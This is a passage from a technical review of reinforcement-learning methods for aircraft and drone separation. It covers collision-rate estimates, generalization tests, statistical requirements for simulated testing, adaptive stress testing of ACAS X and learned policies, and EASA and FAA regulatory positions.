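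Chen and colleagues trained the policy with a cap of 10 aircraft per window and tested it with caps from 1 to 11, using 30 runs for each. The policy met the target of at most 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours with caps of up to 7. The estimated rate was 0.66 with a cap of 7, 3.70 with a cap of 8 and 23.49 with a cap of 10, so the policy missed the target with the cap used in training.

The next table gives results for the heaviest demand, with a departure about every 30 seconds on each route. Without a cap, about 20 aircraft per window would reach the busier bottleneck, twice the training cap.

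| Method | Estimated collisions per 100,000 flight hours | Ground delay | Airborne delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidance, no cap | 205.53 | 29 s | 0 s |
| Learned policy, no cap | 195.51 | 29 s | 71 s |
| Learned policy, cap of 7 | 0.66 | 158 s | 31 s |
| Rule-based method, cap of 4 | 0.74 | 505 s | 15 s |
| No avoidance, cap of 1 | 0.00 | 2,566 s | 0 s |

Without a cap, the learned policy was hardly safer than no avoidance. The cap lowered its estimated collision rate by a factor of about 300 and added 89 seconds to the average total delay. The advantage over the rule-based method is less certain, because Sharifi and colleagues argue that this baseline understates what such methods can do.

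The safety figures depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues estimate collisions. They multiply the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) by about 0.005, the chance that an NMAC is a collision, and by another 0.005, the share of risk that remains when an onboard collision avoidance system is in use. Under these assumptions, the target permits about one NMAC every 2.7 flight hours. With a cap of 7, the policy had about one every 3.8 hours, although the count may treat each time step of a long NMAC as a separate NMAC.

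ICAO's concept forbids taking credit for collision avoidance. Without that credit, the estimate for a cap of 7 becomes 132 collisions per 100,000 hours, or 140 times the target. The policy had no recorded NMACs with caps of 1 to 3, but 30 runs amount to only about 150 flight hours, too few to confirm that it meets the target.

The cap also controls density only approximately. Seven aircraft can arrive at the end of one window and seven more at the start of the next. The schedule assumes undisturbed flight times, so speed changes in the air can move an aircraft into a different window. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these shifts can accumulate in larger networks. They trained and tested on the same routes, so their results don't show how well the method works on new route geometry.

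### Training in denser traffic than expected

A policy that does not perform well enough at its training density might improve if trained in denser traffic. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) tested this in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, using drones that climbed or descended through 16 layers of traffic. The separation standard was 50 meters horizontally and one 50-foot layer vertically. About 5 percent of the drones were changing layers and could maneuver, while the rest flew straight and did not react.

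One study trained policies at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square nautical mile and tested each at densities from 25 to 300. The highest training density, roughly 16,500 drones within a 3 km radius, is deliberately unrealistic.

The policy trained at 25 performed poorly in denser traffic. Its climbs and descents took longer there, probably because it had learned to wait for a gap, which works only when the layers are nearly empty. At most test densities, the policy trained at 2,000 had the fewest losses of separation. It also had fewer conflicts, even though its reward penalized only losses of separation. Groot and colleagues attribute the benefit of training in dense traffic to more frequent and more varied close encounters.

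The benefit disappeared in light traffic. At 25 and 50 drones per square nautical mile, the policy trained at 2,000 had more severe losses of separation than it had in denser traffic. Its rate of separation loss was also no better than that of a geometric method based on MVP.

These results help explain why earlier comparisons with MVP disagree. When Groot and colleagues trained a separate policy for each density, the learned policy had 88 percent more losses of separation than MVP at 25 drones per square nautical mile but 30 percent fewer at 300. Ribeiro and colleagues' policy got worse at high density, but they had trained it in lighter traffic.

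Denser training can also fail. When Chen and colleagues trained without a cap, their policy never learned to prevent NMACs. They warn that in such traffic a policy may learn to make every aircraft hover, or even to make them collide early to avoid further penalties. Their air taxis could change only speed and shared one altitude, whereas Groot and colleagues' drones could turn and change their rate of climb. Harder training traffic probably helps only while the aircraft can still maneuver out of conflicts and the algorithm can find those maneuvers.

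### Varied routes and relative positions

Training can also vary the traffic without making it denser. In Murthy and colleagues' air taxi simulations, training on 10 or 15 randomized scenarios made the gap between performance in training traffic and in new traffic negligible, though the routes stayed the same.

Aziz and Wei also varied the routes. Each training run had two routes crossing at a random angle inside a circle about 30 nautical miles in radius. Between 1 and 20 aircraft entered, 1 to 20 minutes apart, and changed only their speed. The policy receives each intruder's distance, bearing and velocity relative to the ownship, with no map coordinates, so rotating the whole sector by 90 degrees doesn't change these inputs.

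The network is a transformer, a design from language processing that compares all the items in its input with one another. Each intruder is one item, and an extra item for the ownship collects the information needed to choose a speed. Aziz and Wei compared it with a network that used only attention, the weighting method in D2MAV-A. They held three layouts out of training:

- three routes that merge at one point
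- three routes that merge and then meet a four-way crossing
- random routes, each with one turning point, as a stand-in for airspace without fixed routes

The table gives per-run averages for the one-layer transformer and the attention network, from 1,000 test runs with three sets of trained weights. Time in loss of separation (less than 5 nautical miles apart) is the total over all pairs of aircraft, so three aircraft that are all too close to one another for one minute count as three minutes.

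| Layout | NMACs: transformer / attention | Time in loss of separation: transformer / attention |
|---|---|---|
| Training layout | 0.005 / 0.081 | 1,016 s / 2,191 s |
| Merge | 0.001 / 0.005 | 30 s / 225 s |
| Merge and crossing | 0.000 / 0.010 | 97 s / 556 s |
| Random routes | 0.003 / 0.012 | 1,569 s / 1,486 s |

The transformer had fewer NMACs than the other network in every layout. However, the two new layouts with fixed routes were easier than the training layout, which included routes that met almost head-on, a conflict that speed changes can't resolve. Both networks spent much less time in loss of separation in these two merging layouts, so success there is weaker evidence of generalization than it appears.

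On random routes, aircraft spent slightly more time in loss of separation with the transformer than with the attention network. Aziz and Wei suggest that speed changes alone are too limited for this airspace. The policy's inputs also don't include planned turns, so it can't anticipate an intruder turning at a waypoint. The NMAC rate on random routes may be too low, because the simulation could remove an aircraft that had lost separation and was able to stop.

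The transformer performed worse with more aircraft, even within the training range. With seven or more aircraft on random routes at once, it averaged 3,626 seconds in loss of separation and 0.009 NMACs per run, compared with 224 seconds and no NMACs with three or fewer. No test exceeded the training range, since these runs had at most 10 aircraft and those in the other layouts had at most 20. Aziz and Wei also did not test relative positions separately from the new network, so the contribution of each is unknown.

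### Mixed fleets of small drones

The relative positions a policy observes don't show which rules an intruder follows. Sharifi and colleagues studied this problem in a scenario where two companies each flew 10 drones over suburban Dallas. The four routes were about 10 km long, with two merging points and one crossing. Drones entered each route 35 to 85 seconds apart. In the main test, one company's drones were faster and could detect traffic at 1,000 meters, compared with 750 meters for the other company's drones.

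The policies were trained with five random seeds and tested in 300 episodes. When each company had its own learned policy, the fleets averaged 0.22 NMACs (passes within 100 meters) per run, compared with 0.77 for two rule-based fleets and 7.99 for two fleets choosing actions at random. With learned policies, about three quarters of the NMACs were between drones from different companies, although such pairs make up just over half of all possible pairs.

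The safest combination was one fleet using a learned policy and the other a rule-based one, at 0.006 NMACs per run. A likely reason is that the rule-based fleet does not change during training, so the learned policy can adapt to fixed behavior. When both fleets had the stronger drones, the mixed pairing was again the safest, with 0.14 NMACs compared with 0.30 for two learned policies.

These tests used the same routes, number of drones and opposing fleet as training. The study therefore doesn't show how the policies would perform if a third company arrived, one of the companies updated its software, or traffic became denser. In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues study a harder traffic mix that includes airliners and drones that do not cooperate.

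### Drones with position errors

Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, trained one policy with accurate positions and another with random position noise. They compared both with MVP in simulations that included position errors. Both policies lost separation less often than MVP, and training with noise made only a minor difference. The abstract doesn't report the traffic density or number of runs, so these results are not evidence about denser traffic.

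The policies mostly changed speed and stayed on course, which may explain their advantage. With MVP, if the predicted miss distance is 5 meters and the position error is 10 meters, the side on which the intruder is predicted to pass can switch from one update to the next, and the commanded direction switches with it.

The advantage does not extend to every task. *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned agent was less safe than MVP when 10 drones merged to land.

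Random noise is also a milder test than a consistent bias, because random errors partly cancel over successive decisions. Zongo and Wei chose errors that made drones look further apart than they were and approaching drones seem to move away. At the highest error level, two drones 100 meters apart could appear 220 meters apart.

DODA's noise would not remove such a bias, but Zongo and Wei's input filter counters it by shifting the reported positions toward danger. Another option is to train on deliberately misleading positions, though Zongo and Wei caution that errors in actual flights may be larger than in training or follow a different pattern.

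## Testing a policy and judging whether it is safe enough

Sharifi and colleagues count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per run, Chen and colleagues estimate collisions per 100,000 flight hours, and the measure in the 2021 tests of DODA is the number of aircraft that lose separation. Because these measures differ, nobody can use the figures to rank the policies. A useful test needs fixed definitions, suitable comparisons and enough simulated flying to support its conclusions.

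### A test procedure

A designer who wants comparable results could work through six steps:

1. Fix the separation minimum and the NMAC dimensions before training, and publish both.
2. Freeze the trained policy, and test it on traffic and routes that played no part in training or tuning.
3. Run the same starting traffic three times: with the policy, with a geometric method such as MVP, and with no intervention.
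4. Report NMACs and losses of separation per flight hour, with the measures of abnormal maneuvers beside them.
5. Repeat the test at several densities, including some above the training density, and with both random and consistent position errors.
6. Train the policy several times from different random starting points, and publish every result.

Onboard collision avoidance should be off throughout, because ICAO's concept gives separation provision no credit for it.

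Rates per run are hard to interpret. An average of 0.2 NMACs per run is 0.06 per flight hour if 20 drones each fly for ten minutes, but only 0.003 if 60 aircraft each fly for an hour. The tester also has to decide whether two aircraft that lose separation count as one event or two, and whether a long loss counts once or at every time step.

Running the same traffic without intervention shows which failures the policy caused. Suppose 10,000 encounters produce 200 NMACs without the policy and 20 with it, a 90 percent reduction in risk. If 15 of those 20 come from encounters that had no NMAC without the policy, the policy caused most of the remaining risk, and a designer should examine its maneuvers before its detection range.

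The evaluation of the ACAS Xa collision avoidance system is a good model for reporting maneuvers and safety together. *Adaptive Stress Testing* compares it with the older TCAS. Over about 75 million simulated encounters, ACAS Xa lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17 percent. In a separate set of 293,101 encounters, it reversed its instructions 556 times, compared with 1,029 for TCAS, and 52 percent fewer aircraft received an alert. The gain in safety therefore did not come from more frequent or more erratic instructions, which few studies of learned separation make it possible to check.

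Publishing every training run matters because the same algorithm can produce a good policy once and a bad one the next time. If five training runs all produce acceptable policies, the method could still produce unacceptable ones up to 45 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence. This figure describes the training method. An operator who deploys one policy needs evidence about that policy, and needs new evidence after any retraining.

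Controllers can also assess a policy directly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, describes Machine Basic Training, an assessment in which people judge an agent using methods adapted from NATS, the British air navigation provider.

### How much simulated flying is enough

Suppose a policy has an unknown probability *p* of at least one violation per run. The probability of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05:

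*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If a policy completes 100 independent test runs without losing separation, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate of separation loss is 2.95 percent per run. A policy that loses separation in an average of one run out of 34 would have about a 5 percent chance of passing this test.

The same reasoning applies to flight hours. If violations occur independently at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 0.05 when *λT* is about 3. To show a rate below one in ten million flight hours, a tester needs about 30 million hours without a violation. The requirement rises to about 47 million hours if one violation occurs and 63 million if two occur. For a sector test with 30 jets flying half an hour each, 30 million hours would take two million runs, while D2MAV-A's published test had 200 runs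 per sector.

Violations are not fully independent, because one bad situation can produce several. When Taye and colleagues' shaped planner was tested with 16 aircraft, all six NMACs happened in a single run. If every such situation produces six NMACs, 30 million hours without an NMAC give an upper bound of one situation per ten million hours, but six NMACs per ten million hours.

Comparing two policies also takes more runs than most studies use. If one policy fails in 1 percent of runs and another in 0.5 percent, a tester needs roughly 4,700 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Giving both policies the same starting traffic can reduce this number.

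Testers can save far more by simulating only the encounters that need action. If an aircraft has one such encounter every 100 hours, a rate of one NMAC per ten million hours corresponds to one per 100,000 encounters, and 300,000 encounters without an NMAC would be enough. The saving depends on knowing how often each kind of encounter occurs, which testers have to learn from sources outside the simulation.

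### Errors in the simulator

Thirty million simulated flight hours without an NMAC put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, but real airspace also has failures that the simulator leaves out. If faulty transponders cause one NMAC per million flight hours and the simulated transponders never fail, the real rate is at least ten times the target of one per ten million hours, and more simulation runs would not reveal this.

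A simulator can also include realistic events but get their frequency wrong. Suppose a policy fails only in awkward encounters, and in one of every thousand of them. If the simulator produces an awkward encounter every 10,000 hours, the estimated rate is one failure in ten million hours. If real aircraft meet one every 2,000 hours, the true rate is five times higher.

The ACAS Xa results varied widely with the set of encounters used for testing. The same version of the software had an NMAC probability of 0.017 percent in one set, 0.036 percent in another and 1.9 percent in a third. Its improvement over TCAS ranged from 17 to 54 percent.

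The ACAS X stress tests for two-aircraft encounters used a statistical model built from radar recordings of US airspace. Air taxi networks have no comparable record because most of the traffic doesn't exist yet. Even for airliners, the recordings show traffic managed by human controllers, and a learned policy that spaces aircraft differently would create different encounters.

Testers can check a simulator against recorded flights, try a wider range of assumptions about pilots and sensors, and report the worst result along with the average. A claimed rate of one event in ten million hours would still need evidence from actual operations.

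### Searching for likely failures

In ordinary simulation, nothing goes wrong on most flights, so adaptive stress testing uses a second learner to search for failures. This learner chooses the disturbances that the system under test must handle, such as pilots' turns or gusts of wind, and earns a reward for causing a failure, with a larger reward for likelier failures.

Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test airborne collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes how they applied it to ACAS X prototypes while the system was still in development. The reward has three parts:

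- a fixed bonus if the run ends in an NMAC
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it doesn't
- at every earlier step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance

The distance penalty guides the search towards an NMAC. The logarithms make it favour plausible failures, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If one path to an NMAC needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.1 and the logarithms add up to −2.3. If another needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, the product is 0.001 and the sum is −6.9, so the first path scores higher. Without this term, the search could return mostly implausible failures, such as pilots swerving into each other at the last moment.

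The FAA supplied the ACAS X software as a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state, so the search controlled only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight, so the search could return to a promising situation and try different seeds from there. Because this approach does not depend on knowing how the software works, it can also test a neural network.

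In the two-aircraft tests, both aircraft carried ACAS X. Their pilots followed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations. With three aircraft, it found one from 25 of 100. Several patterns recurred:

- **Crossing during the delay.** ACAS X told one aircraft to climb, but the two crossed in altitude before its pilot responded. The aircraft then began its climb from below the other one.
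- **Fast turns combined with steep climbs or descents.** These shortened the time available and made the intruder's path harder to estimate.
- **Pilots who first did the opposite of the instruction.** ACAS X recovered from most of these cases unless the wrong maneuver was very aggressive.
- **Contradictory messages among three aircraft.** The system coordinates in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same vertical rate and gained no vertical separation.

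The developers already knew about the last pattern and were addressing it. It is the most relevant one to learned separation because it resembles the corner cases in which pairwise safety filters fail.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for situations where only one fails. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 flight paths with an NMAC under ACAS X but not TCAS, and 39 with an NMAC under TCAS but not ACAS X. In some of the TCAS failures, TCAS reversed its instructions after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, which brought them back together. A designer could use the same search after retraining a policy, to find encounters that only the new version fails to handle.

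### Stress-testing a learned separation policy

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended the method to traffic with many aircraft. It tested the speed-control agent that Brittain and Wei published in 2019. The sector had two crossing routes and 30 Airbus A320s per run. The aircraft arrived four to six minutes apart, and each received a speed command every 12 seconds.

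They used three kinds of search:

- The **dynamic search** takes over one, two or five of the aircraft and flies them as adversaries, with the same three speed commands as the others. It learns with PPO.
- The **static search** leaves every aircraft under the tested policy and changes the sector's speed limits. After each trial, it fits a statistical model of the number of failures and next tries the setting with the highest plausible count.
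- The **hybrid search** chooses the minimum speed and the number of adversaries, and also flies the adversaries.

The table gives the number of aircraft per run that came into conflict with another aircraft. The paper sometimes calls these events collisions, but the search reward reaches its maximum below 3 nautical miles, so they are probably losses of separation at that distance. The dynamic results are averages over 200 runs, and the others are the highest averages each search found.

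| Search | Learned or guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, 1 adversary | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Dynamic, 2 adversaries | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Dynamic, 5 adversaries | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Static, minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Static, minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Hybrid | 7.00 | 4.80 |

With one adversary, 1.84 of the 2.02 failures per run come from conflicts between the adversary and aircraft under the tested policy. Each conflict counts as two failures, one for each aircraft, so the adversary lost separation in roughly 92 percent of runs. An adversary that chose speeds at random lost separation in about half of runs. The tested policy evidently depends on other aircraft behaving predictably.

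The static results need more caution. All the static and hybrid figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each is an average over about five or ten runs. Taking the highest of many such averages also favors those that are high by chance. The paper doesn't report which speed limits were worst, although a policy that can only change speed would have less room to slow down if the minimum speed were higher.

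Guo and colleagues also added aircraft that had lost communication and held a constant speed. The learned search found more failures than the random search in 11 of 12 combinations. With five adversaries and ten such aircraft, an average of 13.1 of the 30 aircraft failed per run under the learned search, compared with 9.3 under the random search.

One comparison suggests that the learned search can miss failures. With five adversaries, adding a single aircraft that had lost communication raised the learned search's count from 5.30 to 9.11, but raised the random search's count only from 5.20 to 5.56. One aircraft flying at constant speed is unlikely to make that much difference, so the learned search had probably settled on a poor strategy when no aircraft had lost communication.

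Its reward may contribute, because an adversary receives 1 for a conflict, which ends its run, but also a smaller amount for every step spent between 3 and 10 miles from another aircraft. If it receives 0.5 per step at 4 miles, three steps there are worth more than a conflict. The reward also omits the likelihood term, so the search covers failures of any kind, including ones that no real pilot would cause.

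### Why a search does not give a failure rate

The search found an NMAC under ACAS X in 18 percent of starting situations. That figure is not the probability of an NMAC, because the researchers chose starting situations likely to lead to one, and for each of them the search tried up to 2,000 continuations and kept the best. Ordinary random sampling found no NMACs in the same computing time.

In principle, a method called importance sampling can correct for the search by weighting each failure. Suppose real pilots make a certain sudden climb in one encounter out of 10,000, while the search produces it in half of its runs. A failure that follows such a climb should then count as 1/5,000 of a failure. The correction requires the probability that the search assigned to every disturbance, and the total is reliable only if the search covers all the important ways to fail. A search that concentrates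 on the single most likely path doesn't cover them.

A search that finds nothing is also inconclusive. For the other 82 starting situations, either no NMAC was possible or the search missed it. Stress testing is best used to find problems before the long random test begins. Developers can add the failures to the training traffic, but the final test then needs new scenarios because the policy may have learned to handle little beyond those encounters.

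### NASA's framework for drone encounters

Testing on this scale requires a fast simulator. Yarramreddy and colleagues connected a learning program to NASA's Fe3, which simulates many drone flights in parallel on graphics processors. The two programs share memory, so they don't have to copy data back and forth at every step.

Their demonstration had two drones at the same altitude, each starting 4,000 meters from the crossing point and flying at 20 meters per second. The routes met at angles of 20 to 160 degrees, which excludes head-on encounters. Only one drone maneuvered, choosing a heading within 45 degrees of its original route. After each pass of training, the researchers tested the policy on 100 encounters outside the training set.

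The policy had not converged when training ended. The memorandum reports no NMAC rate and no comparison with another method. It reports the closest distance between the drones only until the program classifies the conflict as resolved, and they may come closer after that. In the one flight it illustrates, the drone turns 35 degrees left, 57 degrees right and then 22 degrees left. Some of this turning is needed to return to the route, but a count of turns would be useful in the results.

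The reward also needs checking before anyone builds on it. A run ends when the drone has a clear path to its destination or when the two aircraft collide. In the printed formula, the final reward is 0.75, minus 0.5 if less than a minute remained before the collision, and minus a small penalty for energy use. A collision therefore gives a reward of about 0.25, the same as resolving the conflict 59 seconds before a collision.

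### What regulators ask for

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) divides AI systems into four levels. A Level 0 system processes information with no link to decisions. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. By these definitions, a policy that suggests maneuvers to a controller would be Level 1, one that issues them under human oversight would be Level 2, and one that separates air taxis on its own would be Level 3.

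EASA expects more evidence where the risk is higher and where people rely more on the system. An applicant should define what the system is for and the conditions in which it may operate. The evidence should cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and connect to the overall safety assessment of the aircraft or service. The applicant also has to explain the human role, including how a person can override the system, and how deteriorating performance will be detected after deployment. EASA's paper sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of simulated hours.

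Europe does not yet have specific rules for reinforcement learning. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it links to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning is to follow later. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

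EASA's guidance is slightly ahead of its rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until August 12. Both Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 were still proposals in September.

Even final guidance may leave developers to choose their own methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. One candidate is AMLAS-RL, a method for building a structured safety argument for a system trained by reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision, a very different task from resolving conflicts in a sector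 full of aircraft.

In the United States, the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet on the agency's new AI tool, leaves air traffic controllers responsible for separating aircraft. It sets no approval standard for a learned component that would take over the task.

### The FAA's new tool plans traffic flow

The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA staff can then consider changing schedules or routes hours or days in advance. SMART does not control aircraft, and staff must review its recommendations.

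The FAA says the tool identifies "potential conflicts," meaning mismatches between demand and capacity rather than predicted losses of separation between two aircraft. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) refers to thousands of scheduling conflicts that end up as delays, such as more flights in a given hour than an airport can handle.

SMART therefore belongs to strategic conflict management and is closer to Chen and colleagues' cap on arrivals than to their speed-control policy. It could make tactical separation easier by reducing congestion, but its approval is weak evidence of how the FAA would judge a policy for turning or slowing aircraft. The fact sheet also has no information about what kind of AI the tool uses.

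The controllers' union took the same position before the launch. Its president, Nick Daniels, said in June that "humans will separate airplanes," according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.
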